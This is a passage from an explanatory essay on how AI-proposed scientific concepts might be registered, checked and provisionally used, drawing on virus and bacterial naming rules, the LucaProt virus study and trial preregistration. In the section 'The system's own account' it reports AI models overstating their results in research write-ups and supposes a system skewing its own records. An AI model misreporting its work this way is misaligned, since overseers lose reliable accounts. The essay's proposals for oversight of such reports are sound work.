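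Some microbiologists wanted Candidatus names to be treated as valid, but the committee responsible for the code rejected a proposal to do this in 2020. *SeqCode* (Hedlund, Chuvochina and colleagues, 2022) then set out a separate code under which a genome sequence can serve as the type for a valid name. A bacterium that nobody has grown can therefore have a valid name under the new code while its name remains provisional under the older one.

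Virologists have no equivalent of Candidatus. *The International Code of Virus Classification and Nomenclature* (2025), the rulebook of the International Committee on Taxonomy of Viruses (ICTV), gives a name no official status until the committee's members approve it. The ICTV accepts viruses that nobody has seen or grown, as long as a public database holds a sequence that covers all the major protein-coding genes. It used to classify viruses by their shape, chemistry and hosts, but *Recent advances in the inference of deep viral evolutionary history* reports that it now relies mainly on how their sequences are related. The ICTV also has no rule of priority, so virologists gain no claim to a name by publishing it first.

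The battery company could copy much of this existing practice. The type for K could be a frozen copy of the network that computes it, and some stored cells with their readings. Without a type, K could change whenever the company retrained its system, and two engineers might argue about K without noticing that they meant different quantities. If chemists later found a way to measure K in the laboratory, their procedure could replace the network.

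### The virus groups that LucaProt proposed

RNA viruses copy themselves with an enzyme called RdRP, so virologists look for new ones by searching for its gene. Ordinary searches compare sequences with known ones and can miss distant relatives. In *Using artificial intelligence to document the hidden RNA virosphere*, Hou, He and colleagues (2024) trained a network called LucaProt on 5,979 examples of the enzyme and 229,434 other proteins. They then searched 872 million predicted proteins from 10,487 collections of RNA sequences from around the world. They reported 161,979 potential virus species in 180 "supergroups", which they consider comparable to the official ranks of class and phylum. Only 21 of the supergroups contained viruses that the International Committee on Taxonomy of Viruses (ICTV) had already classified at those ranks.

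The network added less to these totals than one might expect. A conventional search that Hou and colleagues ran on the same data found all but 444 of the 513,134 virus sequences and all but 23 of the supergroups.

In tests, LucaProt wrongly flagged only 0.014% of proteins that were not the enzyme. At that rate, 872 million proteins would produce about 122,000 false hits, so a hit needs other evidence. Hou and colleagues required each supergroup to contain the enzyme's characteristic patterns and to resemble no protein from cells. They also sequenced both the DNA and the RNA in 50 new samples, because an RNA virus should show up only in the RNA, while a gene from a cell should show up in both. All 115 supergroups in those samples passed, and a more sensitive test on 17 of them gave the same result. The researchers could not test the other 65 this way because the public data had no matching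 DNA.

This is good evidence that the sequences come from RNA viruses, but much weaker evidence that the supergroups are real kinds. Hou and colleagues say that viruses this distantly related have diverged too far for sequence or structure to reveal their true evolutionary history, and they don't know what most of the viruses infect.

The ICTV has not adopted the supergroups as a set. It added four phyla and eight classes in 2025, far fewer than the 159 supergroups it had not classified. One obstacle is the rule about complete sequences, because some viruses have their genes on separate pieces of RNA and LucaProt finds only the piece that carries RdRP. Another obstacle is time. The ICTV approved 1,563 new species in 2025, and at that rate it would need about a century to approve 161,979.

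The argument for Artimaviricota, a phylum it did accept, was more specific. According to the proposal in *Summary of taxonomy changes*, these viruses from hot springs have an RdRP that differs more from the usual pattern than that of any other recently proposed phylum, and its structural features link it to another family of enzymes.

Other researchers did not wait for the ICTV. *Viral community composition of hypersaline lakes* sorted its sequences into the 180 groups before the LucaProt study had appeared in a journal. *Metagenomics reveals cryptic circulation of zoonotic viruses in Nigeria* was more careful. When LucaProt flagged a sequence that conventional methods did not recognise, the researchers examined it by hand and kept it as a candidate only if other evidence supported it.

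Some later accounts also dropped the original paper's qualifications. The University of Sydney's *Over 160,000 new virus species discovered by AI* (2024) left out the word "potential" and called all 161,979 species new, although Hou and colleagues had compared their results with earlier studies and counted only 70,458 that no one else had found. In *Studying the Deep Evolution of Viruses*, Lytras, Ghafari and Grove (2026) write that only LucaProt could detect 60 of the supergroups. The original paper puts that number at 23 and uses 60 for groups that earlier studies had missed or barely explored. Other writers have kept the caveat, and *Artificial Intelligence in Virus Detection* calls the species "putative".

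Proposed classifications can also get lost. *Uncovering hundreds of exogenous and endogenous RNA viral RdRp sequences* describes 1,609 virus proteins that a public database listed as uncharacterised. In many cases, the paper that first reported the sequence had assigned it to a group, but the database record omitted this. A public register that listed each AI-proposed concept with its current status would help with both problems. This is an inference from what happened to LucaProt's groups and to the database records.

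### Four checks on a provisional concept

The register could also record which checks a concept has passed. Four stand out from the history of science and from current research.

| Check | Where it stands | Error it catches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depositing predictions before a test | Existing practice in clinical trials and protein science | Adjusting a claim to fit the result | Waiting for new data |
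| Confirmation by separate instruments and models | Existing practice for instruments; an inference from history for models | Artefacts of one instrument or dataset | A second laboratory or a second round of training |
| A record of what the AI saw and discarded | Existing practice in part; the full record is an inference from priority disputes | Copying, and lucky results picked from many | Storage, and the loss of trade secrets |
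| A neutral panel with the raw material | Existing practice for new elements; an inference for AI | Mistakes and omissions in the discoverers' analysis | Many hours of experts' time |

Some evidence suggests that depositing predictions changes results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, when few researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, 17 of the 30 published trials found a benefit. Only 2 of the 25 published later did. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

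The method fails if nobody compares the deposit with the final report. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in leading medical journals with their registered plans and found that only nine had reported their outcomes as planned.

A company that wants to keep K secret can still deposit its forecasts by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file that contains them, then releasing the file after the test. The hash is a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. But the company could also deposit a thousand different sets of forecasts and release only the best one. The register should therefore show how many deposits each company has made, and overseers should count any that it never releases as failures.

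The number of discarded concepts matters for the same reason. Suppose that chance would produce a result as good as K's once in 1,000 tries. If the system tested only K, that is strong evidence. If it tested 1,000 worthless concepts and reported the best, the probability that at least one would do this well by luck is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

But it may be impossible to count the concepts a system discarded. K's network adjusted its weights many times during training, and there is no obvious way to divide that process into separate concepts. Forecasts about new cells avoid the problem, because the search for K ended before anyone had data on those cells.

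A record of what the AI had seen would have helped with the dispute over the CRISPR-like enzyme system, in which a rival team had used Claude for its own unpublished work. Some developers already publish part of such a record. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* compared its test proteins with the closest matches in its model's training data. This works well for proteins because similarity between sequences is easy to measure. It would be harder to show that no document in a huge text collection had described K in other words.

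Two models can also be less independent than they appear. *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research* reports that LucaProt gets its structural information from ESMFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. A virologist who used ESMFold to confirm a LucaProt hit would partly be consulting the same model twice. AlphaFold works differently, by comparing many related proteins, but Lytras and colleagues explain that all current methods rely heavily on one public database of measured structures. About a quarter of its 34,000 virus structures come from two viruses, HIV-1 and the virus that causes COVID-19.

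Disagreement between methods can also be hard to interpret. Four other search tools found fewer than 42% of the viruses that LucaProt had found and the conventional search had missed. LucaProt may be able to detect viruses that the other tools cannot, or many of its extra hits may be mistakes. A second model might also express the same information differently, as the pendulum program did each time researchers restarted it. Checking whether the two models make the same predictions about new cells would be better than looking for a number that matches K.

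Virology also shows that a critic can test proposed categories when the raw data are public. An earlier study of ocean samples had proposed five new phyla of RNA viruses and described two of them as "dominant in the oceans". Edgar (2023), in *Known phyla dominate the Tara Oceans RNA virome*, pointed out that the study had assigned 28,353 sequences to known phyla and only 886 to the new ones. He found no code or abundance tables to support the claim, so he wrote his own analysis and ran it on the public raw data. One of the supposedly dominant phyla, Arctiviricota, accounted for 0.01% of the sequence fragments from the Arctic Ocean. Another proposed phylum fell inside a known order, and two sequences from a third closely matched proteins from single-celled algae and so might not be viral.

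Edgar had led a competing survey of RNA viruses, so he was not a neutral judge. But the raw data were public, so others could check his analysis too. The working group on new elements had similar access to raw data, and it also had members from outside the rival countries.

Panels can fail by relying on too few people. In the round that approved Artimaviricota, the ICTV's executive committee rejected three of 115 proposals and asked for substantial revisions to 13. The wider membership then approved the other 112 with hardly any votes against them, so almost all the filtering had happened earlier. There would also be no experts on K to appoint to a panel, and the company could hold back awkward data. The panel should at least get the frozen network and cells that it can test itself.

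### The system's own account

Letting an AI system report on its own concepts would be much cheaper, but recent evidence suggests that such reports can be unreliable. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI described an experiment in which two models were asked to invent an AI training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated how well their methods worked.

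Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so their improvement is weak evidence that they had become better at inventing methods. Nobody could have known this without finding out what the models had been exposed to.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are a small sample, and the authors may have preferred their own approach, but they were better placed than anyone else to notice when a competent-looking study had missed the point.

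In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues propose that scientists choose which experiments to run while an AI system continually reviews its hypotheses against the results. The system would also keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis that led to it, which would make it harder to forget failed hypotheses or to invent one after seeing the data. This approach is not yet common practice.

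But an AI system that overstates its results could also skew its records in its favour. Software outside the system's control should record each hypothesis with its date, and laboratory instruments should send their readings directly to that software. The AI system could still add its interpretation but should not be able to edit anything else.

### Using a concept before validation

If K does predict failures, the company would lose a great deal by ignoring it until every check was complete. One compromise is to let engineers use a provisional concept to choose experiments but not to support safety claims. If K is wrong, an engineer who uses it to choose a cell to dissect wastes an afternoon, while a company that uses it to judge packs safe could ship ones that start fires.

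Drug researchers already work in roughly this way. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes how Google's AI system Co-Scientist proposed drugs for an aggressive leukaemia. Researchers chose some of the candidates and tested them on four types of cancer cell in the laboratory. One compound, KIRA6, worked much better on one type than on two of the others. These results are a good reason to study KIRA6 further, but they are not enough to justify giving it to patients.

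The company could delete every sentence about K from the safety file and check whether the rest still supports the conclusion. If it does not, the engineers need more evidence in familiar terms. This rule is an inference from drug testing.

K could still distort that evidence. Suppose that a tenth of the packs have a high K and that 5% of these fail, while 0.5% of the others fail. The overall failure rate is 0.95%. If the engineers used K to choose the most promising packs for testing, they would see a rate of 0.5% and underestimate the failure rate by almost half, in a report that never mentioned K. They should keep a random sample of packs for the safety tests and use K only to choose packs for other experiments.

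The rule should also be one-sided. If K suggests that a design is dangerous, the company should investigate before the launch, even though K is provisional. Most such warnings might be false, so a high K would be a reason to test the design further, not to abandon it.

The main objection is that people will rely on a useful concept whatever its official status. Researchers used LucaProt's supergroups before the study had passed peer review, and microbiologists had used Candidatus names for thirty years before the code gave them any priority. Medicine has stricter rules, but Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, estimated that 21% of US prescriptions for common drugs were for uses that regulators had not approved. Nearly three quarters of those uses had little or no scientific support.

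The objection seems right about what people do, but the rule is still useful. Doctors can prescribe a drug for an unapproved use, but the manufacturer generally cannot advertise it for that use, and anyone can look up which uses are approved. The company could likewise list every decision that used K. If K later turned out to track the test chamber, the engineers would know which decisions to revisit.

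Withdrawing a concept can be harder than restricting it. In 2011 US regulators approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker ran another trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Permission to use K could instead expire on a fixed date unless K had passed the agreed tests, so that ending it wouldn't require a long dispute. The engineers would also have to keep taking their old measurements in the meantime, so that they could go back to using them if the permission expired.
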